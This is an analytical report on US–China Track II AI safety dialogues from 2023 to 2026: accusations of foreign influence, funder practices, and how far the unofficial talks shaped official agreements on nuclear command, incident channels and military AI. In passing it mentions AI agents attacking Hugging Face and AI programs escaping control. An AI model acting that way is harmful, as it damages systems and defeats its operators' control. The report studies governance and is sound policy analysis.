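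On 21 July six members of Congress, led by Lance Gooden of Texas, asked the acting attorney general to investigate. In their letter, which relies heavily on Lyman's work, they asked whether groups that campaign on AI infrastructure or export controls should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026). The Act requires people who do political work for a foreign government or other foreign "principal" to disclose it. The letter names Singham and the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party, but does not mention Sanders's panel.

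| Document | Main targets | AI safety funder named | US–China AI dialogue named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, October 2023 | Horizon, RAND, CSET | Open Philanthropy | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, March 2025 | BAAI, Inspur, supercomputer makers | None | None |
| Human Rights Foundation announcement, December 2025 | Two Chinese laboratories and their university partners | None | None |
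| Bitcoin Policy Institute, May 2026 | Xue, Zeng, Singham, Wyss, Oak Foundation | None | None, only Sanders's panel |
| Office of Rep. Gooden, July 2026 | Singham, Party for Socialism and Liberation | None | None |

*Beijing's Trojan Horse* (2026), from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, singles out the Future of Life Institute, which funds AI safety research, because Tegmark spoke on the panel and because the institute started a PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance in 2024. It concedes that the institute is not Chinese-funded "in any direct sense" and names its largest donor as Vitalik Buterin, who made his money in cryptocurrency. The newsletter counts an organisation as part of an influence operation if its work reliably helps China, whether or not the people inside know it. Under that definition, a funder could not clear itself by opening its accounts.

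Lyman's own remedy is more reasonable. He wants Congress to require disclosure of foreign money behind American non-profits' policy advocacy, which could affect dialogues he never mentions. Depending on how Congress defined advocacy, such a law might cover support for dialogues from Minderoo, which is Australian, and Tallinn, who is Estonian. The foreign agents law is a poorer fit because it applies to those acting for a foreign principal, and an American foundation does not do so by paying a Chinese professor's air fare.

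### State posts and the benefit to Beijing

The critics are right that Xue and Zeng are not ordinary academics. Xue is a counsellor to the State Council and chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, and Fox News links Zeng to the same committee. Singer and colleagues, who do not object to such contacts, describe Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Zeng has written for the state newspapers China Daily and Global Times, and Chinese state television has interviewed both men.

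The argument is compatible with both men being sincere. The Chinese government can stop people from travelling and punish those who embarrass it, so Americans mostly hear from Chinese experts whose opinions it tolerates. Xue may honestly believe that talk of a race is mistaken, but his audience is still unlikely to hear from a Chinese scientist who thinks the Party is the danger.

China would also gain if the United States slowed down alone. Lyman notes that the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its AI data centres while its newspapers deplore the cost of American ones. A freeze on construction in Virginia would not stop construction in China. This is a serious objection to a one-sided halt like the one in Sanders's bill, but a much weaker objection to measures that bind both countries, unless one assumes that Beijing would cheat.

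Supporters of the dialogues can reply that Xue's posts are the reason to talk to him, because a foundation that wants its ideas to reach the Chinese government gains little from inviting someone the government ignores. Each side also persuades the other. Chinese scientists at IDAIS have endorsed limits that would burden Chinese companies, which is hard to explain if they attend only to slow down the Americans.

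Beijing may not want the American backlash against AI. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts are worried about it. Chinese firms sell parts to American data centres, and if Washington slows its own laboratories, it will probably try to slow China's too, most likely by cutting off chips. The analysts are unnamed and their private worries don't bind anyone, but those worries make it less convincing that China simply gains from the backlash.

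The longest reply to the claims of foreign influence is *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* by the blogger Andy Masley (2026), which reviews the evidence on data centres, including Lyman's reports. Masley accepts that China has reasons to interfere and that groups linked to Singham may have helped block a project in one or two places. Beyond that he finds ineffective bot accounts, some negative coverage in state media and fringe organisations with little reach, all of it tiny next to ordinary local opposition. Fox News's coverage of Lyman's report contains an example of this limited reach. A CodePink video against a data centre in Utah, posted on a Sunday, had 356 likes by early Monday afternoon.

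Masley also cites two polls by the news site Heatmap. Voters were evenly split on having a data centre near them in August 2025, but 71% were opposed and 21% in favour by May 2026. The polls can't show why opinion changed, but a campaign would have to be very effective to move it that far, and nobody has found one. Masley's judgement is more credible because he has little sympathy for the backlash. He describes himself as pro-market and blames the opposition on a reflexive hostility to building things.

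Samm Sacks, the expert on Chinese technology who joined unofficial AI talks in China that summer, came to a similar conclusion. She said in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) that Chinese state media usually exploit arguments Americans are already having. Other experts in the article also found it far-fetched that China was driving the backlash.

Neither Masley nor Sacks was answering the charge about state posts, which still stands. The practical response is disclosure of each guest's official positions and each donor's name. An organiser can publish both, and a senator can read out the guests' positions before the discussion starts. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue would struggle to meet that standard because it has left some of its Chinese members unnamed. American critics have good reason to ask who those members are, even though the members may have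 good reasons for staying anonymous.

### Did the grants change?

The clearest public evidence suggests an increase in funding. As the Trump–Xi summit opened in May 2026, two weeks after the panel, ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* reported that Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers with a China background and was "set to fund more in the US-China AI space". An undated Coefficient Giving advertisement on the job site Jobera seeks a China specialist to help it support Chinese contributions to AI safety and useful cooperation with the West, and gives IDAIS as an example. The advertisement is more open about this work than Coefficient Giving's grant record for the Safe AI Forum, which mentions neither China nor a dialogue.

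Coefficient Giving says on a recruitment page that it expects its division covering AI and biological risks to make about $1 billion in grants in 2026, and that its main constraint is people rather than money. Most of that money will have nothing to do with China, and an organisation that is recruiting has reason to stress its need for staff. But it is also looking for someone fluent in Mandarin to find more China-related work to fund, which suggests that it is not retreating from the subject.

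Other donors also kept giving openly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's donors supported the Oxford China Policy Lab in 2026, which suggests they were not anxious to avoid the word "China".

Political caution may have strengthened funders' habit of describing grants vaguely, but the dates suggest the habit came first. Open Philanthropy's vaguely worded grant for Matt Sheehan's work at Carnegie dates from March 2022, before Politico's article and long before the Sanders panel. General support grants had also been common for years.

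The Packard Foundation's smaller grant for IDAIS in 2026 could reflect caution about China or a tighter budget. The Safe AI Forum's refusal of money from AI laboratories has no stated link to China.

Since 2016, Chinese law has made it difficult for Western funders to support organisations inside China, so American politics does not explain why so little Western money reaches them. A foundation considering a grant in Beijing would already have faced many legal questions before Congress took an interest. Nick Corvino argues in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* that Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks.

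Legal review is the most likely change, since any competent lawyer would now check a Chinese co-host against the Entity List. This is an inference from the rules, because the funders' pages and grant records cited here do not describe how funders vet Chinese partners or mention any dropped recipient or rejected application. Foundations seldom announce such decisions, so a few donors could have quietly given up on China with little effect on the public record. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has discussed his organisation's image in connection with effective altruism, the movement with which its founders sympathised, rather than China. He told Semafor, as TNW reported, that the name "definitely has a lot of baggage".

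## What the unofficial channels contributed to government talks, 2023 to 2026

Donors who pay for private contact with China and critics who oppose it both assume that these meetings can change what governments do. The official talks on AI offer a way to check this. Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders reached five understandings on AI, and private experts had worked on something similar before each one.

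| Date and place | Official step | Earlier unofficial work |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023, near San Francisco | Biden and Xi agree to hold talks on AI | Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue since 2019; first IDAIS meeting a month before |
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials meet but issue no joint statement | Briefs from Brookings and IAPS on what to discuss |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi affirm human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Same principle in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue by April 2024 |
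| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to start an official dialogue | Chinese experts' public calls for one |
| September 2026, New York and Washington | A first session, then agreement on an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | IDAIS proposal for incident reporting, 2024 |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | According to Washington, agreement that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI | Brookings–Tsinghua principles on AI-enabled weapons |

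The right-hand column proves very little, because unofficial dialogues have covered so many subjects since 2019 that almost any agreement would resemble something a participant had proposed.

Reused wording would be better evidence if it were unusual, unlike "human control," which anyone could have written. The American glossary from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, for example, counts permanent harm to 20% of the world's population as an existential risk. If that number appeared in a government text, its origin would be fairly obvious.

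People can also carry ideas between unofficial dialogues and government talks. An expert who attends a dialogue and later briefs negotiators may influence them, but former officials also bring government ideas into private meetings. Testimony from officials is more direct evidence, but officials tend to remember their own part in a success, and few would want to credit a foundation-funded meeting with a rival. The best evidence would be a dated memo from a participant to a negotiator, followed by a matching change in the official position.

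### The agreement to talk

Julian Gewirtz, senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk that the White House pushed hard to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda and that Beijing at first gave the idea a "cold shoulder". He said Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls and did not want to discuss safety in the middle of a heated competition. The two presidents eventually discussed the subject, as did Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat.

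Gewirtz leaves open whether the Americans persuaded Chinese officials or wore down their resistance. He thinks the officials came to see that the world expected leadership from the two most powerful countries, and that China had little to lose by talking about AI.

In Gewirtz's account, officials persuaded other officials. He does not mention Track II, but he was previewing a summit on a podcast, and he could see the American side much better than the Chinese one. It is unclear what happened inside the Chinese government before it changed its position. By then, Chinese members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had spent four years discussing military AI with Americans, and they could have told their contacts in government that the subject was less of a trap than it seemed. This is plausible, but no source cited here confirms it.

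Biden and Xi agreed to hold official AI talks in November 2023, a month before the delegates to the digital economy dialogue recommended holding them before May 2024. The Geneva meeting took place on 14 May, and its closeness to the delegates' target date can make the unofficial channels look more influential than they were.

The briefs that IAPS and Brookings published shortly before the Geneva talks came too late to have much influence, since both governments had presumably chosen their delegations by then. The Chinese delegation was more interested in export controls anyway.

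### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most likely example of unofficial influence is the November 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on nearly the same principle at least seven months earlier, and some members of the Chinese team, such as Fu Ying, knew which officials to tell about it.

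The idea was older on the American side, though. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who later led the American team in the dialogue, ran the Pentagon's policy office when it produced that review. So the principle probably passed from the US government into the dialogue.

It is unclear whether the dialogue helped Beijing accept the principle. Chinese specialists agreed to it in private before their president endorsed it in public. If they reported this to their government, Chinese officials would have known that their own experts saw no danger in the wording. If they did not, the private and official agreements may have been reached independently. The principle was fairly easy to accept, since few governments would want to announce that a machine might start a nuclear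 war.

Gewirtz's account can't settle this, because he was explaining how AI safety got onto the agenda and did not discuss the nuclear statement. But it does offer an explanation that does not involve Track II, which is that the White House kept asking and Beijing decided it had little to lose by agreeing.

Concordia AI also credits officials. Its newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) says that the Geneva talks "produced" the nuclear agreement. That sentence gives no evidence, but Concordia's view deserves some weight because it helps run unofficial meetings and has no obvious reason to play them down.

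The dialogue may well have made the principle more familiar in Beijing, but the evidence is far too weak to call the statement a product of Track II. A Chinese official's account of why Beijing agreed, or a memo from Tsinghua to the foreign ministry dated before November 2024, could change that judgement.

The statement also left most of the practical work undone. It covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but AI could still analyse warnings of an attack or recommend a response to a commander with ten minutes to decide. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's security centre considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and on detailed ways to assess and control the risks. Unofficial groups could be more useful on these practical questions than they were on the principle, because the work requires examining possible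 failures one by one.

### Eight dialogues, then twelve

Formal talks on AI risks stopped after Geneva. Gewirtz says the Trump administration did not want them, which made them a "non-starter." Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked the idea of AI safety. During that time, an American participant could bring home an excellent proposal from a Track II meeting and find nobody in the White House interested.

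The number of unofficial dialogues nevertheless seems to have grown. Concordia AI counted eight in its May 2024 report on AI safety in China, and Kimmel cites a Concordia count of 12 in September 2026. If both counts measure the same thing, that would be a 50% increase in a little over two years.

The two figures may not be comparable. Kimmel gives the later one, 12, in a parenthesis and calls the dialogues "Track IIs" between China and the West. He does not say whether it includes Track 1.5 meetings, dialogues that have ended, or those that discuss AI among other subjects. His sentence covers the two years since the last official talks, so the 12 could be the dialogues active in that period or every dialogue Concordia knows of. Some of the increase could come from older meetings that Concordia had not heard about in 2024. "The West" includes Europe, so neither figure is limited to US–China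 dialogues.

Even a real increase in private talks would be weak evidence of influence, because it would have happened in the two years when the governments held no formal talks on AI risk. The more likely explanation is that the lack of official talks made private ones more attractive, and donors were willing to pay for them. A count also gives a dinner for ten professors the same weight as a two-day crisis exercise with retired generals. It would be more useful to know how many participants briefed a serving official afterwards, and how many of those officials still had their jobs when official talks resumed.

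### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Gewirtz attributes the American change of mind to Mythos, the Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. He says the administration began to take AI safety more seriously in the month after Anthropic started briefing people on it. Unofficial dialogues had warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks for years without any comparable effect. Matt Sheehan, speaking on the same podcast, thought the Americans were the ones pressing for AI to be discussed at the summit, though he stressed that he had no inside information.

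Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18 weeks.

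Threats from non-state groups had been on the Brookings–Tsinghua agenda in November 2025 and again in February 2026. The dialogue may have influenced the government talks, but a model that could help ordinary criminals break into hospitals would have been reason enough to discuss the subject. Sheehan doubts that Beijing shares this worry to the same degree, and suspects that Chinese officials fear the United States much more than foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the Communist Party under Xi plans obsessively for the worst case. He thinks Chinese officials have worried less about AI and biological weapons because of their assumptions about what AI could do, which may be changing.

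Track II participants did keep asking for official talks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to be revived, and in February Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Such appeals may have made it easier for Beijing to accept Washington's request for talks, but they can't explain why Washington made it.

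### What Chinese experts expected

Concordia AI's newsletter collected the views Chinese experts published around the summit, most of which were modest. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague and a regular participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She proposed exchanges on how to test AI systems, scenario exercises, work on terminology, and a way to communicate about incidents. She considered cross-border AI risks the most pressing, such as the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors, and warned that a country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

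Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai focused more on the terms of cooperation. She wrote that China would share information about incidents and testing methods if the United States did the same, but would not join a risk assessment system that Washington had defined alone. She did not want "AI security" to become an excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. She also thought poorer countries must have a part in governing AI. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign policy think tank, put more emphasis on China and the United States, arguing that only they had the resources to lead the world towards an effective system.

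Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising". Cai is deputy director of the centre that published this assessment, so it should not count as an opinion separate from Cai's.

Other Chinese commentators were suspicious of American motives. Asia Times (2026) reports that state media and commentators saw the planned September talks as a sign that Washington feared losing the AI race. They pointed to AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries, and expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced. China's foreign ministry dismissed calls by American technology leaders to slow AI development as "fear-mongering".

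These writers don't speak for the government, and experts who opposed the dialogue had little reason to say so the week Xi agreed to it. Still, the writers' hopes were close to what American Track II participants wanted. Cai's concern about one-sided rules was also a likely source of trouble, because American officials were tightening chip controls and accusing Chinese companies of copying American models while proposing to cooperate.

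### Trade officials take over

By July the governments were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The meeting would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

The meeting was in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the US side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reports that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. They also wanted a shared understanding of common goals and threats. Greer said export controls were not on the agenda for the AI discussion, a clear change from Geneva.

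The two governments described the same day differently. Bessent said they had agreed to set up a dialogue. China's commerce ministry said they had held the first one, under the existing mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua covered the subject in one sentence at the end of its report, which China Daily reprinted as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

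Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed on a channel for AI incidents. According to the American account in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The White House said the new Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

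The Venice IDAIS statement had called for incident reporting two years earlier, and Xiao, who takes part in a long-running dialogue, had specifically proposed an incident channel in May, four months before the governments acted. Her involvement makes this a somewhat stronger case than the nuclear statement. But Bessent presented the notification system as an American proposal, and the July attack on Hugging Face by AI agents had just given both countries a clear reason to want one. An American official could settle the question by saying where the idea came from.

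The larger difficulty for unofficial groups is knowing whom to persuade, because neither government has one agency in charge of AI. In Geneva, the North America department of China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation. By September 2026, He Lifeng, a vice-premier responsible for the economy, was leading, and the commerce ministry was announcing the results. Published accounts of the New York talks show no role for the Cyberspace Administration, which writes most of China's binding AI rules. Sheehan had hoped the economic planning agency would lead. He Lifeng's old ties to that agency may give it some influence, but trade negotiators have other priorities.

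Responsibility in Washington is just as scattered. The Treasury leads the talks, while the Commerce Department controls chip exports. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, describes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as favouring chip sales to China and Bessent as more hawkish, and says Trump acknowledged both views. Bessent's department also helped draft new chip restrictions in November, so he was helping to limit China's supply of chips as well as asking it for openness about AI accidents.

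The existing dialogues are poorly suited to this arrangement. The American members of the Brookings–Tsinghua team know the Pentagon best, and the Chinese team's most senior member comes from the foreign ministry, so their contacts would have been ideal for talks between diplomats and defence officials. Their advice now has to reach a finance minister and a trade negotiator, probably through people they have never worked with.

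Putting AI under the trade mechanism has another drawback. Kimmel wants export control disputes kept in economic channels so that they do not disrupt the safety talks, but the safety talks are now in an economic channel too, at least according to China. If another tariff dispute stops the trade meetings, the AI dialogue could stop with them.

### Shenzhen

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) described the November meeting as the next exchange on AI's risks and benefits. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the coming Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met on 19 November. The accounts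 of their meeting cited here do not mention a session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether officials ever held one separately.

The presidents did discuss AI. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in more than one way, including that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" would start without a person.

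The two versions would have very different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then selects its own targets. This would satisfy the second version, because a human launched the operation, but violate the first, because the drones selected the targets.

Xinhua's wording was vaguer still. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the agency's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control". That sentence does not mention the military. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contained the military agreement. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

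This commitment is, for now, weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement. It covers far more weapons, but it depends on what the people present remember, whereas the White House put the 2024 statement in writing.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but did not say what these would be or when negotiations would begin. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The NPR report connects the announcement to pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, but there was no major breakthrough.

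Comparing Xiao and Sun's May proposals with what was public by late November gives a rough measure of how far their ideas had advanced.

| Proposal in May 2026 | Official position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents (Xiao) | Agreed in September |
| Exchanges on testing AI systems (Xiao) | Bessent expected them; no exchange reported |
| Joint or parallel scenario exercises (Xiao) | None reported |
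| Work on shared terms (Xiao) | The White House reported agreement on "super intelligence" |
| Extending the nuclear principle to other nuclear powers (Sun) | None reported |
| Detailed controls on AI in nuclear systems (Sun) | None reported |

"Super intelligence" is hardly shared vocabulary, since Xinhua's English report from Shenzhen still referred to AI. The Shenzhen meeting was an unusually good opportunity to take up Sun's proposal to widen the nuclear principle, because Russia's President Putin met Trump and Xi there. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The passages quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) do not mention AI.

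Unofficial groups may help more with carrying out the Shenzhen agreement than they did with reaching it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. Commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation unless somebody defines which decisions belong to humans. Liao also complained of a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have been writing and playing through such scenarios since their early rounds, but have published little about them. Their glossary also includes a demanding definition of human control over a weapon, which negotiators could use as a starting point. If later official texts borrowed the scenarios or the definition, that would be evidence of influence, which is missing for the earlier agreements.

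### Whether good faith is necessary

Chris McGuire, a former American official who studies technology competition with China, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. If he is right, the official dialogue is mostly for show, and the private meetings that prepare for it help it appear genuine.

Kimmel does not name McGuire, but describes China hawks who hold much the same view. They think China has little reason to give anything up in direct talks and can use long negotiations to delay measures it dislikes while looking like a responsible power. They also point to China's slow and incomplete enforcement of earlier promises on trade and hacking. In 2015, during a state visit to Washington, Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. Kimmel himself calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable,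 because it depended on a judgement about intent that neither country trusted the other to make.

Language is also a problem. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American safety researcher might hear a promise to keep AI systems from escaping their operators' control, but in Chinese policy the phrase can also mean protecting the country's own technology from foreign threats.

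Kimmel accepts most of these complaints but thinks they don't make cooperation hopeless. He would leave export controls to trade officials and accept that the two countries will never agree on censorship. For the many remaining risks to both countries, he would start with exchanges of information that require little from either side and ask for more only if they worked. He is sceptical of grander schemes such as Plan A, which would include declarations of computing power and a pause in AI training by 2029. China might see such a deal as a hidden attempt to hold it back. He notes that Beijing now seems to be racing for parity in nuclear weapons instead of accepting limits while it is behind.

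Kimmel and the hawks are closer than they look, since both doubt that China would accept verified limits on its most advanced AI. They disagree about whether smaller steps are worth taking without such limits. The answer depends on how much good faith each step needs. A pause in training needs a great deal, because a country that secretly continued would gain an advantage. A warning that a dangerous program has escaped needs much less, because the sender usually wants help stopping it. Warnings can still fail if a government is too embarrassed to send one, or sends it only after the damage is done.

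Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials see a more hard-headed reason to talk, which is that the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument holds even if McGuire is right, because a delegation that negotiates in bad faith still reveals something by the questions it asks and the subjects it avoids. It is less convincing as a reason for more Track II meetings, because China's delegates can learn about American weaknesses in the same way, and they will be more careful about what they say if they read that their hosts value them for intelligence.

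Sheehan's argument for cooperating on tests also relies on Chinese self-interest. He says Chinese companies test their models for extreme dangers much less thoroughly than American ones do, partly, he thinks, because they already have so many government rules to follow and don't want to add voluntary work. He argues that if Americans explained in general terms how they test, China could test better for its own reasons, and everyone would be a little safer. He acknowledges that sharing test methods carries the proliferation risk that IAPS described.

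The chip dispute lends the hawks some support because it gives Beijing another reason to keep talking, whatever it thinks about safety. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said during the Shenzhen summit that China needed to stop the "spiral" of new export controls, and that Trump was Xi's best option. Promising more cooperation on AI is an easy way to keep him friendly. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, saw a similar calculation in Washington, which he thought wanted to manage the risks together with China while keeping its own technological lead.

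Kimmel also suggests that the US government ask for public comments on the AI talks, as it did for its new trade board with China after the May summit. Companies, scientists and safety organisations could then propose subjects and describe early signs of danger. This would make outside influence easier to trace, because anyone could compare the submissions with what the negotiators agreed.
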